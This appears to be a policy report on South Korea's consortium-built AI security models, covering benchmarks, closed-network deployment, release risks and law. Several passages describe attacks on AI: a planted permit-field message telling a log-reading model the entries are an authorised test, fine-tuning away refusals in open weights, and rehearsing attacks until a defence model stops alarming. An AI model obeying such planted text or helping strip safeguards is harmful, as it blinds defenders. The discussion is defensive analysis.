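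CyberGym has a similar gap. It doesn't penalize failed attempts, although the July rule at least makes a model commit to one answer. According to noze, an open search for new flaws reported in the CyberGym paper produced 759 crashes in already repaired versions of 60 projects. Only 35 of those crashes still occurred in the latest versions, and they came from nine previously unknown flaws. In a public body, the few people who do the repairs would also have to sort through such crashes.

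The tests also use the wrong software for Korea. CyberGym consists of memory errors in programs written mostly in C and C++, so it has no tasks like the database flaw in the district office's permit page. It does not suit the standard framework for Korean government websites either, because that framework uses Java, which prevents most memory errors. ExCyTIn-Bench uses logs from Microsoft products. Neither test would show whether the models can read the logs of Korean security products or the Korean comments in a ministry's source code.

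Neither tests repairs. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) partly fills this gap with 920 tasks in which the model has to find a flaw, prove it exists with an input that triggers it, and then write the repair. Korea already finds more flaws than it fixes, so this would be a more useful target for the project than the original CyberGym.

The benchmarks also have no live opponent. In ExCyTIn-Bench, the attack is already over and only logs remain. A real intruder may delete the logs, notice the investigation and change methods. Testing an attacking model on a network without defenders, as AISI did, overstates its ability. The consortium's two models also cannot serve as each other's final test after months of training together.

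A model may also score well on a test because it has already seen the answers. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop, but a 61-point gap is reason to be cautious about results on old tasks.

CyberGym's tasks come from flaws disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. Wang and colleagues compared newer tasks with older ones and found no strong effect of leaked answers on the models of their day. That check cannot cover a model trained in the autumn of 2026. Open-source projects publish their fixes, and by then all of them will have been online for more than a year, so the model could have seen them in training. In ExCyTIn-Bench, the questions outside the test set cover the same eight attacks on the same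 fictional company, Alpine Ski House, as the test questions. The paper recommends the benchmark for training models by reinforcement learning, but a team that used it this way would raise its score partly by teaching the model the details of that company.

### A fair comparison, and who would run it

Critics quoted by 박 in September argued that the ministry should not lower its standards for a model because it is Korean. Companies already sell security products that use commercial or open-weight AI, so the sensible test is to run the new models and existing ones under identical conditions and compare how well each finds and verifies flaws, how many false alarms it raises and how it analyses attack and defence scenarios. Kim Seung-joo, a professor at Korea University's graduate school of information security, wanted the government to clarify its aim first. Using an independent Korean model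 is a different goal from building a security AI that can compete with the best in the world, and he thinks the second goal would rule out restricting the project to particular Korean models.

This is a better standard than either benchmark target, provided that "identical conditions" includes the harness, the number of attempts and the amount each system may spend. The comparison should include GLM-5.3, because an agency could run it on its own machines, and a leading American model for as long as Korea has access to one. Testing the original EXAONE as well would show how much the security training added, and testing an ordinary fuzzer would show how much the AI added. The tasks could cover the same range as those AISI used in July 2026 to compare open-weight models with private ones. Those tasks range in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert, and they include attacks on websites,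 which CyberGym lacks.

Korea could also build its own test from the public-sector flaws that Project Canopy found. Once developers have repaired a flaw, there are versions of the code from before and after the repair, which is all that CyberGym's method needs. The organisers would have to keep some of these flaws unpublished and out of the training data until the test was over. That would take discipline, because Theori leads Canopy and also belongs to the consortium.

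The choice of evaluators is the weakest part of the current plan. Members of the consortium are to do the main testing. Naver Cloud named only one outside body to 장, the National Security Research Institute, and 최 reported that the institute had backed the bid. Everyone choosing the test tasks would therefore have a stake in the project. The institute's results could still be accurate, and it has good reason to want them to be, because it works for the state on secret systems.

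The ministry's review committee could close this gap by running or commissioning the comparison itself. Choi Dae-seon, who heads Soongsil University's AI safety research centre, said the country needs realistic benchmarks and independent verification at the same time as the model. Korea's AI Safety Institute could also do the comparison, since it has already agreed to work with Anthropic on testing AI agents. Whoever does it would need the hidden tasks ready by the February review.

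## Use in public bodies and closed networks

Bae promised the model to the public sector first but did not name an agency, and neither the ministry nor Naver Cloud has publicly named one since. The National Intelligence Service (NIS) supervises security at ministries, local governments and state-owned companies, so using the model first at any of them would fulfil his promise. The consortium includes no ministries or local governments, which leaves a few state companies and institutes as the most likely first users.

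### Who could be first

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power runs the country's nuclear plants and many of its hydroelectric ones. KEPCO KDN is the IT subsidiary of the state power company KEPCO. Both are prospective users, and 김 also lists them as sources of training data. A trial at either would therefore somewhat overstate how well the model performs elsewhere, because it will have learned from that company's own records. A trial at an agency that gave no data would be a better guide.

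KISTI, the science and technology information institute, also supplies data, and it runs the national research network. That makes it an obvious site for the science and technology trial, though nobody has confirmed that it will be used.

The consortium has listed seven fields for its trials but has not said which member will host each one. The table matches fields to members by what each member does.

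| Field | Likeliest host among the members | Public body? |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, KEPCO KDN | Yes |
| Science and technology | KISTI | Yes |
| Finance | Financial Security Institute | No, financial companies fund it |
| Telecommunications | LG Uplus | No |
| Defence | Korea Aerospace Industries | No |
| Aerospace | Korea Aerospace Industries | No |
| Semiconductors | None obvious, although HyperAccel designs AI chips | No |

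LG Uplus is the guess in the table most likely to be right, because 최 reported in August that the company would run trials under LG's original, separate bid. If the matching is right, only two of the seven fields would involve using the model in a public body, and neither would test it on the work of a ministry or a city hall.

The NIS could also be an early user. At an international cyber defence exercise in September 2026, it fielded what it called the world's first "AI defence team", according to *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026). But nobody has linked that team to the security model project.

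Much else is undisclosed, including which systems the model would be allowed to read, who would buy the hardware, and who would be responsible if the model took a public service offline.

Some public bodies may get the model without deciding to adopt it. According to 박, the project is designed for security companies to put the finished model back into their own products, so an agency that already buys one could receive the model in an upgrade. Han reports that the consortium will also offer small security companies an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running elsewhere. Products on a closed network could not use the API and would need the model inside them or on a server next to them.

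### What the rules allow

Many Korean public bodies keep their office network cut off from the public internet, so staff browse on a second computer or in a separate virtual desktop. Staff cannot reach online AI services from the office network, but an agency can run a model inside it if the installation passes security review. This is the easiest case for the security model, and the consortium is developing technology for it.

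The government is moving away from isolating everything equally. Under the newer framework, N2SF, an agency grades its information as classified, sensitive or open and protects it accordingly. The NIS established N2SF in 2025 and added it to the basic national cybersecurity guidelines in 2026, according to Digital Today's *KISA steps up support for public sector N2SF adoption*. The main effect for AI is that staff can use outside AI services on open information, which no longer needs the same isolation as secrets.

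박 (2026), in *[긴급 공공 보안진단]〈하〉AI 활용 넓히고 보안은 강화…N2SF 전환 속도내야*, reported that in July many agencies still did not know where to begin with N2SF. They had also been applying the grades differently. The NIS was preparing a common guideline for the end of 2026, modelled partly on American practice, according to 박 (2026), in *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대*. Until agencies apply it, two of them could grade the same server log differently and reach opposite conclusions about where a model may read it.

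KISA is funding a 4.5 billion won programme to support the change. In June it chose six consortia, and KEPCO KDN is one of the bodies taking part. KEPCO KDN is also one of the most likely trial sites for the model, so it will be rebuilding its network rules at about the time it tries the model out. It could plan for the model in the new network from the start, but it could also find it hard to tell whether a change in the number of alarms came from the model or the network.

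The NIS is also revising the separate rules for cloud services. 방 reports that the NIS draft, which was out for consultation in September, uses the same three grades. For sensitive and open information, the systems that hold the data would have to stay in Korea, but the supplier's management systems and staff could be abroad. The draft would also allow flexible exemptions from security verification for special-purpose services, such as generative AI that handles only open information.

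The exemption will rarely help a security model, because source code, login records and lists of unrepaired flaws are generally not open information, and some may count as classified. The looser rule on location matters more and would expose the Korean model to foreign competition. If the draft takes effect, a foreign company could handle sensitive public-sector data in a Korean data centre while its engineers work overseas.

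A version hosted by Naver Cloud would need approval too. At present, a cloud provider needs both a certificate from the ministry and verification by the NIS to sell to public bodies. From the second half of 2027, just as the project ends, it will need only the NIS verification. Existing certificates will stay valid until they expire.

The NIS tests security products and network equipment, and it reviews new IT projects before agencies carry them out. According to the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), the product test is based on the National Intelligence Service Act and the E-Government Act. An agency that skips the test faces no legal penalty but can lose marks in its official evaluation.

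The security model with its harness is an agent that picks its own tools, and none of these reviews was designed for one. 방 reports that the service's AI safety evaluations have so far concentrated on language models and that it plans to extend them to agents. In December 2026 the NIS is also due to issue an "AI security playbook", which will set out compulsory security measures for AI systems in public bodies, and a guide for agencies that want to test their own AI systems by attacking them. The consortium therefore began building in September without knowing the rules its first customers would have to follow. It has time to adapt, but it would be sensible to do so in the February version.

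### Running the model on site

Korean public institutes already run language models on their own machines. *KAERI-GPT* (Yeom and Yu, 2026) describes how the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute extended a language model trained for nuclear engineering to its secure environment. The model helps researchers find and analyse technical documents, which is much less risky than defending a network because a wrong answer does not shut anything down. The project still shows that a closed network does not in itself prevent an institute from using a language model.

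The first obstacle is memory, because all the parameters have to stay loaded on the GPUs. The 300 billion parameters planned for February take up 300 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or 150 gigabytes at 4 bits. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory. The chip costs below assume 50 million won per B200, the price implied by 장's valuation of Naver's 4,000 B200s.

| What the agency runs | Weights at 8 bits | B200s and chip cost | Weights at 4 bits | B200s and chip cost |
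|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 300-billion model | 300 GB | 2, 100 million won | 150 GB | 1, 50 million won |
| One 700-billion model | 700 GB | 4, 200 million won | 350 GB | 2, 100 million won |
| Attack and defence models, 700 billion each | 1,400 GB | 8, 400 million won | 700 GB | 4, 200 million won |

These figures are minimums because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of jobs running at once. Two of the 4-bit configurations in the table leave 10 or 20 gigabytes free, which is too little for long investigations. The agency also has to buy a server to house the chips, power and cool it, keep a spare, and employ someone who can run it.

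That is a small purchase for a nuclear operator but a large one for a small agency. KISA's support programme for N2SF averages 750 million won per consortium, and the chips for both full-size models at 8 bits would take more than half of that.

Such an agency would also leave the hardware idle most of the time. If it produces two million log lines a day, at 50 tokens a line, the model has 100 million tokens to read. If the 300-billion-parameter model uses one parameter in twenty for each token, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly an hour on one B200 at 40% of its peak speed. Real work takes longer because the model writes more slowly than it reads and rereads the same lines during an investigation. Even at five times the estimate, the chip would be idle for 19 hours a day. Sung Nako of Naver Cloud expects much heavier use, with models analysing network traffic in real time all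 year round, but a small office doesn't have enough traffic or money for that.

Small agencies would do better to share a server in a government data centre, as long as the centre keeps their data separate. Sharing brings back the danger of collecting details of many agencies' weak points in one place, so the centre would need stronger protection than any of the agencies using it need.

The other way to cut the cost is to use a smaller model. LG CNS said it would optimise and slim down the model for public bodies and banks that cannot use an outside cloud, but did not say how. One method is to store the parameters less precisely. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so 4-bit storage rounds much more coarsely. Another is to train a small model to imitate the large one. Either method can make the model less capable, and the losses may fall on rare cases, such as an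 unusual log format, that have little effect on an average score. The most relevant score for an agency is therefore that of the compressed model it will install, but the consortium's published targets do not mention one.

A model on a closed network goes out of date unless someone brings in each new version, on an encrypted drive or through a gateway that lets data in but not out, and checks that nobody has altered it on the way. Copying 300 gigabytes takes an hour or two, but approval may take much longer. The National Intelligence Service (NIS) requires a fresh application when the configuration of a tested product changes, and it has not said publicly whether new model parameters count as a change. If they do, an agency could be using an old model for months after the consortium has released a better one. Otherwise, the agency could end up using a model that behaves quite differently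 from the one the NIS tested.

Threat information goes out of date faster but is easier to carry. A list of addresses that attackers are using fits in a small file, and the harness can search it without any retraining. If the list is delivered weekly, it is three or four days old on average, plus the time taken to compile it. The NIS already shares threat information with public bodies, so its system is a natural source. Daily deliveries would be worth the effort, because attackers can now turn a published software fix into a working attack very quickly.

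Running the model on closed networks also conflicts with the consortium's plan for improving it. According to 김, the consortium wants to use what it learns in the field to develop the model further, while closed-network operation is meant to let organizations use AI without sending internal data outside. If the model misses an attack at a power company, the developers need to see logs that the company may not release. Staff could rewrite the incident with invented names and addresses before handing it over, but that is slow, skilled work, and the trials last only about a month.

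### From a scan to a patch: an invented case

In this invented case, the district office with the faulty permit page installs the defence model and uses it to check the website's source code. The model flags 40 possible flaws, including one in the permit page's database query.

The harness then tries an attack on each of the 40 in a sealed copy of the site, and nine succeed. The model ranks the nine by potential harm and puts the attack on the permit page first, because anyone on the internet can reach the page and the database holds residents' records.

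On Tuesday the office's only security officer goes through the nine findings. She repeats the attack on the permit page and gets other people's records, which confirms the flaw. The company that built the site reviews the corrected query the model proposed, tests that residents can still look up their permits, and installs it on Thursday night. On Friday the model repeats its attack on an updated copy of the site, and the attack no longer works.

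This can go wrong in several places. One of the nine is a false alarm, because the attack works only on the copy, which lacks a filter that protects the real site. The officer loses a day finding that out. After a few such days, she may start approving the model's reports without checking them, or ignoring them.

A missed flaw is worse, because nobody notices it. One of the 31 places where the test attack failed has a real flaw, but only a logged-in user can reach it and the copy of the site had no user accounts, so the office files it as harmless. The office could limit the damage by keeping a record of all 31, retesting them with each new version of the model, and asking people to test the site as well. There may also be flaws that the model never flagged.

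The most common failure is probably that known flaws go unrepaired. The maintenance contract for the site ran out last year, and the officer cannot change the code herself. She can set the firewall to reject any permit number that contains anything except digits, which stops this attack within minutes but leaves the flaw in place. The other repairs wait for next year's budget. If each of the nine reported flaws takes half a day to confirm and two days to repair and test, one website takes 22.5 working days. With twelve similar systems, one person would need 270 days, more than a working year, for a single round of scans.

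An agency short of staff gets more from the model by using it to write and test repairs than by using it to scan more code. It would be better to limit the first scans to systems the agency has the capacity to fix.

### Keeping the model within limits

LG CNS relies on the same safeguards against loss of control and misuse of the model that it plans for its attack simulations: a sandbox (a sealed environment), minimal access, monitoring and human approval. Jeon Eun-suk said the monitoring would alert staff to problems immediately and a person would have to approve every high-risk action.

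These principles are sound and suit a closed network, but their value depends on details that LG CNS has not published, especially what counts as high-risk. Reading a log is safe, shutting down the permit service is high-risk, and disconnecting one employee's computer is somewhere in between. If the definition is too narrow, the model could interrupt public services by mistake, and if it is too broad, staff will face dozens of approval requests a day and approve them without reading them.

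Approval also takes time, which matters most at night, when an intruder can get far into the network before the officer wakes up. The office could let the model disconnect a single computer for an hour without approval, because anyone can reverse that, but require approval before it touches a server that residents use. This exception would be narrower than full autonomy, but it would still break Jeon's rule if LG CNS counts disconnection as high-risk.

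Limited access also protects against attackers who plant misleading text for a language model to read. An attacker could type into the permit field that the following entries belong to an authorised test and need no report, and the model would read this in the log. Developers can train a model to treat such text as data, but they cannot yet guarantee that it always will. If the model can read logs but not delete them or change settings, the worst outcome is a missed alarm. Fooling an attack model that holds passwords for live systems would be much more dangerous, so agencies should let it work only on copies of those systems.

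On a closed network, the agency has to do the monitoring itself because Naver Cloud and LG CNS cannot watch from outside. The office has one security officer. Unless the suppliers place staff on site or a shared centre takes over the monitoring, anything meant to happen "immediately" will wait until she next checks the screen.

### Where the findings would go

A flaw in a district office's own website concerns only that office, but if the flaw is in a product that 200 other offices use, they need to know about it before an attacker does. South Korea is building a system to share this information under the National AI Strategy Committee's roadmap for handling reports from outside hackers. Once a public body has repaired a reported flaw, it would make the flaw public, with or without names.

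The committee set out three steps. The first is a pilot in 2026, which the NIS leads for public bodies and the science ministry leads for companies. In 2027 the two are to issue detailed guidelines and widen participation. The last step is to change the law, including adding an exemption from the ban on entering networks without permission. 방 reports that eight public bodies and seven companies took part in the pilot, with results due in November. Ministries and operators of critical infrastructure would come next, followed by local governments.

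The roadmap does not cover flaws that an agency finds in its own systems with its own tools, such as an AI model. It would not require the district office to report the permit flaw, or to fix it within the 90 days that the committee gives as an example for outside reports. The government could close this gap by applying the same deadline to flaws that agencies find themselves.

When the flaw is in a shared product, the model's output suits the process well. The US Defense Department, whose programme is one of the committee's examples, asks for the product and version, steps to reproduce the flaw, proof that it works, its likely effect and a suggested repair. A model with a sealed test copy can produce all of that. The report would go to the product's maker, and KISA would probably coordinate. For small bodies, the committee wants KISA or a similar organisation to receive the reports first,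 sort them and help with repairs.

Sorting the findings will be a lot of work. In the Pentagon's 2016 pilot, hackers sent in 1,189 reports, and only 138, about one in nine, described valid flaws. Automatic testing should make a larger share of the model's findings valid, but the model will also produce far more of them. If 290 public bodies, the number covered by the NIS's early 2026 study of AI use, each passed on ten findings a year, the total would be 2,900, more than the 2,525 reports KISA's reward scheme received in 2025. Many would be duplicates, since agencies that use the same government software framework would all find the same flaws in it.

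Two NIS databases could help. One, due by 2027, will record the software components in each public system, so that a flaw found at KEPCO KDN could lead to a warning for every other body with the same component. The other, a national vulnerability database due in 2028, will collect flaws from public lists, the NIS's own work and a separate reporting channel. If the security model arrives in the summer of 2027, public bodies will be able to find flaws quickly at least several months before the country has a single place to track them.

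## Open release and the risk of misuse

The consortium plans to publish its models as open source for commercial use, according to Financial News. LG is training one of the two models to attack computer systems, so an open release could give criminals and hostile states the same tool as Korean defenders. The danger would depend mainly on how much the tool adds to what attackers can do with models they can already download.

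### What the consortium will release

It is unclear whether the release includes the attack model. Financial News uses the plural "models", but 김's Korean report on the same plan uses 모델, which can mean one model or several.

The government's wording has become firmer. In July the ministry only "aimed for" (지향) open source in its call, as it had in its earlier projects for specialised models, 방 reported. By 3 September the government planned to release the results as open source, according to Money Today.

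In AI, "open source" often means only that the developer publishes the weights, which are enough to run and modify the model. A fuller release adds the training code and sometimes the data. The Asia Business Daily reported that the plan for Motif Technologies' models in the independent foundation model programme listed weights, code and optimisation libraries. The announcements about the security models contain no such list. It is also unclear from them whether the harness is included, and an attacker would gain much more from weights with a good harness than from weights alone.

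The main release should come when development ends, in July 2027. But Han (2026), in *Two-Way Race Over ‘Proprietary Security AI’… SKT vs. Naver Cloud*, reports that the government will "release" an interim model after five months so that its performance can be assessed. That could mean a public download in February or just a copy for the reviewers. A public download would make the weights available to anyone four months before the field trials.

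The consortium has not announced a licence. A licence could forbid using the model for attacks, which might restrain a Korean security company but not a ransomware gang.

### Reasons to publish

A security company with the weights can adapt the model to its own product, run it on its own machines and keep using it if Naver Cloud raises its prices or drops the service. Open release would also help the companies in SK Telecom's losing bid, which otherwise get nothing from the project. It would help very small firms less, because the chips for one full-size model cost at least 100 million won. Many of them would use a hosted version anyway, and LG CNS says it is preparing both a managed service and an on-site product.

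Publication would also let outsiders inspect the models. A university with no stake in the project could measure false alarms on Korean logs or look for hidden behaviour trained into the models. This would partly make up for the consortium's reliance on its own members as evaluators, but outsiders would find problems only after everyone had the weights. If a few independent laboratories had early access, they would find some of these problems before release.

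Supporters of open release can also argue that what the public pays for should belong to the public. The public is paying for only a small part of the computing, because Naver Cloud supplies most of the GPUs. It has a better claim based on the data, because some of it comes from state-owned companies.

The last argument for open release is that attackers already have strong models. GLM-5.3 is free to download and can turn published software fixes into working attacks. If the Korean attack model is no better, withholding it would inconvenience Korean companies and barely affect hacking groups.

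### Reasons to hold back

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. When researchers bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could add a filter within weeks because the model ran on servers the company controlled. If Naver Cloud released an open model, it could later publish a safer version, but attackers would still have the old one.

Safeguards built into an open model are also weak. Developers usually give a model further training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by training it on examples in which it complies, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A separate filter is even easier to defeat, because the attacker can leave it out. The attacker can also leave out the monitoring and human approval that LG CNS plans, since they are part of the installation, not the weights.

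Refusals are a poor fit for a model designed to carry out attacks. A security officer in a district office might need the model to break into a copy of the office's permit page to confirm a flaw. A thief would make the same request, and the model usually cannot distinguish the two.

Another concern is the training data, which include data held by Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, KEPCO KDN, the Financial Security Institute and LG Uplus, according to Financial News. If these include firewall logs, they could reveal which products a power company uses, how it names its servers and what kind of traffic sets off an alarm. A model could learn such patterns without memorising specific lines, so filtering out names and passwords might not be enough. It is unknown how much of this detail will remain after the data are cleaned.

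Holding back only the attack model would not solve this problem, because both models learn from the same security data, as 박 reported.

An attacker with a copy of the defence model could also rehearse an attack against it in private, changing the details until the model no longer raised an alarm, and then use that version on an agency running the same model. If the model were hosted instead, the supplier could notice thousands of strange attempts and block the account. Agencies could reduce the risk by training their own copies further and keeping other detection tools, but small offices are unlikely to do the extra training.

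Some in the Korean security industry already see attacks with open-source AI as a new threat. On the day bidding closed, 김 (2026), in *[K-미토스③] '국산 보안 AI' 업계 시각은…"오픈소스 공격 탐지·추적 갖춰야"*, reported calls for technology to detect and trace such attacks, and for realistic environments to test it in. The consortium could help by studying how its attack model tends to behave and releasing detection rules with the weights. Those rules would work best against people who use the model unchanged.

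### How foreign companies control access

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest cyber models on their own servers and choose who may use them. In September, Anthropic was allowing only a limited number of verified institutions to use Mythos 5.1 because of the risk of misuse, 김 reported.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme lets verified business customers and security professionals use the company's most capable models for "dual-use" work, which could serve either attack or defence. Applicants must identify their organisation, describe their intended use and be willing to answer further questions before and after they get access. OpenAI admits that these checks cannot stop all misuse and combines them with its other safeguards.

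The advantage of this approach is that the supplier can watch for abuse and end access. But users who have done nothing wrong can also lose access, as Korean members of Project Glasswing did in June.

A Korean gatekeeper would avoid the main problem with an American one, because Washington could not order it to shut out Korean users. This weakens the sovereignty argument for open release. To be independent of foreign suppliers, public bodies need a model that Koreans control and copies they can run themselves, neither of which requires releasing the model to everyone.

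If Naver Cloud ran the vetting scheme, it would decide whether its competitors could use a model built partly with public resources. KISA would be a better choice, since it already works with security companies and doesn't sell a rival product.

### How much the model would add

Publishing a model is most dangerous when it lets attackers do something they could not do with the models already available for download on the release date. In October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best private ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, anyone in July 2027 will be able to download a model about as capable as the best private models of around December 2026.

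Against that standard, an attack model that only met LG's 80% target would add almost nothing to general hacking ability. The risk would grow if the project exceeded its targets, for example by matching the best global models, which is LG CNS's goal. The consortium promised to publish the model before anyone could know how capable it would be.

Even a mediocre model could be unusually good at attacking Korean systems. The plan's supporters expect the model to benefit from Korean data that foreign companies lack. Attackers also lack this data, but an openly released model could give them some of the data's benefit.

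A test before release could measure both effects. The testers would first remove the Korean model's safeguards, as an attacker would, and then give it and the best downloadable model the same harness, tasks and budget. They should also test the two models together, because an attacker can use both. For a fair comparison, the pair should get the same total number of attempts as each model gets alone. For example, each model might get two attempts at every task when working alone and one when working with the other.

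| Tasks solved | Korean software (50 tasks) | Other software (150 tasks) | Total (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best downloadable model, two attempts | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| Korean attack model, two attempts | 35 | 75 | 110 |
| One attempt by each | 40 | 115 | 155 |

Adding the Korean model to what attackers already have doubles the number of successful attacks on Korean software, from 20 to 40, while the gain on the other tasks is only five. Release looks safe if judged by total score, because the Korean model scores lower than attackers' existing tools. A test on CyberGym alone would not show the increase in successful attacks on Korean software.

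A second test, with human testers, would be slower and more expensive, so it makes sense only if the first finds a gap like that. One group of moderately skilled testers would attack a practice network with existing models, and another would have the Korean model as well. Comparing how many in each group got in, and how long they took, would show whether the extra ability matters in practice.

The data need a separate check. Staff from the power companies could test the model with questions about their networks, and should put the same questions to the version of EXAONE from before the security training. If the earlier version does equally well, the information was probably already public or easy to infer. If only the new model answers correctly, it has learned something that should not be published.

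The ministry should set the pass mark before the results arrive. By then, the companies will have spent a year on the models and promised them to their partners, so everyone involved will have a reason to play down any gap.

### Between full release and none

Publishing only the defence model would reduce the risk of misuse somewhat, because the weights with the most attack training would stay private. But a model that can find a flaw in order to repair it has much of what is needed to exploit it, and others could train it further for attack. The companies also plan to combine the two roles after the project, and a promise to release only "the defence model" would then offer little protection.

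A staged release would start with public bodies and the consortium, then extend to vetted security companies, and end with publication of the weights. During the delay, defenders could run the attack model on widely used Korean software and fix the flaws it found. Open models elsewhere would also keep improving, so the Korean one would add less to what attackers could already do by the time it came out. Delay would help less with the data problem, because a power company may keep the same network design for years.

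Vetted users could use the model through a hosted service or run it on their own machines. The hosted service is easier to control, but closed networks need local copies, and someone could steal a copy. A theft would have much the same effect as publishing the model, except that defenders might not know it had happened.

The consortium could also train a public version without the infrastructure operators' data and keep a restricted version for agencies. This would be feasible for LG's attack model, which starts from a finished EXAONE model, because LG could repeat the security training on a smaller set of data in weeks. It would be much harder for Naver Cloud if it mixes the sensitive records into pre-training, because removing them reliably would mean restarting it.

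The best of these options is probably to release a public version without the infrastructure data, only after it passes the test, and to restrict everything else to vetted users. Security companies would still get a model to build on, but it would perform somewhat worse on Korean systems unless they applied for the restricted version. That is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping a nuclear operator's data out of a public download.

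### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places special safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing. The implementing decree reportedly sets the threshold at 10²⁶ cumulative training operations. Under Article 32, these developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister.

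The security models will probably stay well below the threshold. The earlier estimate for Naver Cloud's training run was 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a seventh of it. The estimate for all three suppliers' GPUs combined was about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which covers two models.

Naver Cloud could get close if it used all 4,000 GPUs on one model for the full ten months:

4,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 26.3 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations

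The ministry's GPUs would add about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to bring the total just over the 10²⁶ threshold. But pre-training on that scale is unlikely, because a model that uses 35 billion parameters at a time would have to process about 480 trillion tokens, some 30 times the 15 trillion in the earlier example of a pre-training run.

The threshold is based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is a poor guide to how well the model can break into a network. A modest amount of specialised training can make a model much better at hacking. A Korean model could therefore surpass GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity without triggering any duties under Article 32.

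Other parts of the act depend on how people use a model. The act classes some AI in areas such as energy supply and nuclear safety as "high-impact" and imposes duties that include risk management and human oversight. These duties could apply if a nuclear operator let the security model act on important systems, but they would not stop the consortium from publishing the weights. The act also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, and this exemption might cover some uses by the intelligence service.

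The ministry and the consortium will therefore probably decide whether to release the model. The ministry's position is awkward because it both sponsors the project and oversees the act. It could partly address this by asking an outside body to run the misuse test and agreeing in advance to publish the main result.

### Who would check the models

Korea's AI Safety Institute is the obvious candidate. The act gives it a legal basis for work on AI risks and safety evaluation, and it is due to work with Anthropic on testing models and agents under the June agreement that 김 reported. The institute would need help from security specialists and access to realistic Korean systems, but it would have less at stake than the companies that built the models.

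Naver Cloud did not name it to 장 as an evaluator and plans to have consortium members do most of the performance and safety testing. The companies have not said publicly what "safety" covers or which result would delay a release. Checking that the model follows instructions and protects personal data would be useful, but it would not measure how much the model helps an attacker.

The selection process gave bidders little reason to plan early for release and misuse. Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026) lists 30 points for technical ability and experience, 30 for development goals and 40 for market potential and wider effects. None of these headings mentions misuse, although the judges may have considered it under one of them. The ministry could correct this at the February review by asking for a written release plan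 and a first misuse test on the interim model before anyone outside the project can download it.

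## One national model, several models, or a frontier model

The Naver Cloud project is one of several ways to spend public money and GPUs on AI defence. Kim Seung-joo, the information security professor at Korea University, also wants investment in a system that combines many Korean and foreign models and replaces them as better ones appear. Bae also wants a Korean frontier model, which would cost far more.

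| | Security model | Mixed system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | GPU time worth about 20 to 30 billion won | No official estimate | About 4.7 trillion won |
| GPUs | 256 B200s, plus 4,256 GPUs from the companies | Enough to run models, none to train them | About 10,000 Vera Rubins |
| Progress | Interim version due in February 2027 | Similar systems already exist | Development due to start in 2027 |

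### The case for a specialised Korean model

Supporters want a security model that Korea controls in a crisis and can trust with secrets. An agency with its own copy can keep using it regardless of what the US government orders, and can use it to process source code and logs that must stay on site.

The government also wants to give Korean security companies a model they can all build on, to help them compete as foreign rivals push harder into the Korean market. 박진형 of the Electronic Times reported in September that foreign security companies work with OpenAI and Anthropic and use the newest models to develop products and look for flaws, while Korean companies struggle to get the same access. Few Korean companies could afford to train a large model alone.

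The Korean models have also improved since Bae called them too weak in July. When he reported to the cabinet on 25 August, they were only somewhat behind the main Chinese open models, according to 박수형 of ZDNet Korea. By then, LG AI Research had built a model with 750 billion parameters, the largest in the country. If LG bases its attack model on that one, it won't need to enlarge a smaller model first. Z.ai turned a strong general model into GLM-5.3 in much the same way.

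Korean companies can already share GLM-5.3, which is free to download, so a Korean model has to offer them something more, such as knowledge of Korean software and attackers, or the assurance that updates will continue.

### Kim Seung-joo's question

The day after the award, Kim Seung-joo published a column asking whether the country wants a Korean security model or the best possible defence against attackers who use AI. He wrote that the ministry's policy makes sense if the goal is a Korean model, provided the result can compete with the world's best. For the best defence, in his view, no single model has to be best at everything, and it matters more that defenders combine commercial models, open models and ordinary security tools well.

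Kim compares the choice to running a football club. The club can train one Korean player to be the best in the world in his position, or build the best team from good Korean and foreign players. He prefers the team because AI changes so fast that the leading model may be out of date in six months, and a defence built tightly around it would weaken too.

Kim likens the project to a country's duty to arm itself, and writes that Korea definitely needs its own model for times when foreign AI is unavailable and for work with classified material. But he objects to putting all the limited money and GPUs into training one. He thinks the ideal is to have both, so the disagreement is about how to divide the budget.

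The consortium's plan already includes agents and a harness, but a harness that works only with EXAONE and HyperCLOVA X would lose most of the benefit Kim describes. Building it to accept any model would take little work now and much more after the security companies have connected their products to it.

### How MDASH works

Kim's main example is MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding flaws in source code. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes how more than 100 specialised agents take the code through five stages:

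1. **Prepare:** MDASH indexes the code, studies past changes and maps the places where an attacker's input could enter.
2. **Scan:** "Auditor" agents search the code and write up each suspected flaw with their evidence.
3. **Validate:** Other agents argue for and against each finding, to establish whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and exploit it.
4. **Dedupe:** MDASH merges reports of the same flaw.
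5. **Prove:** Where the type of flaw allows it, an agent builds an input that should trigger the flaw and runs it.

If a system like this checked the district office's website, it would first mark the permit number as outside input. An auditing agent would then flag the database query. Another agent might object that an earlier check removes everything except digits, and the system would drop the finding if that check existed. If three pages used the same faulty query, the office would get one report. Finally, an agent would enter a command in place of a permit number on a test copy of the site.

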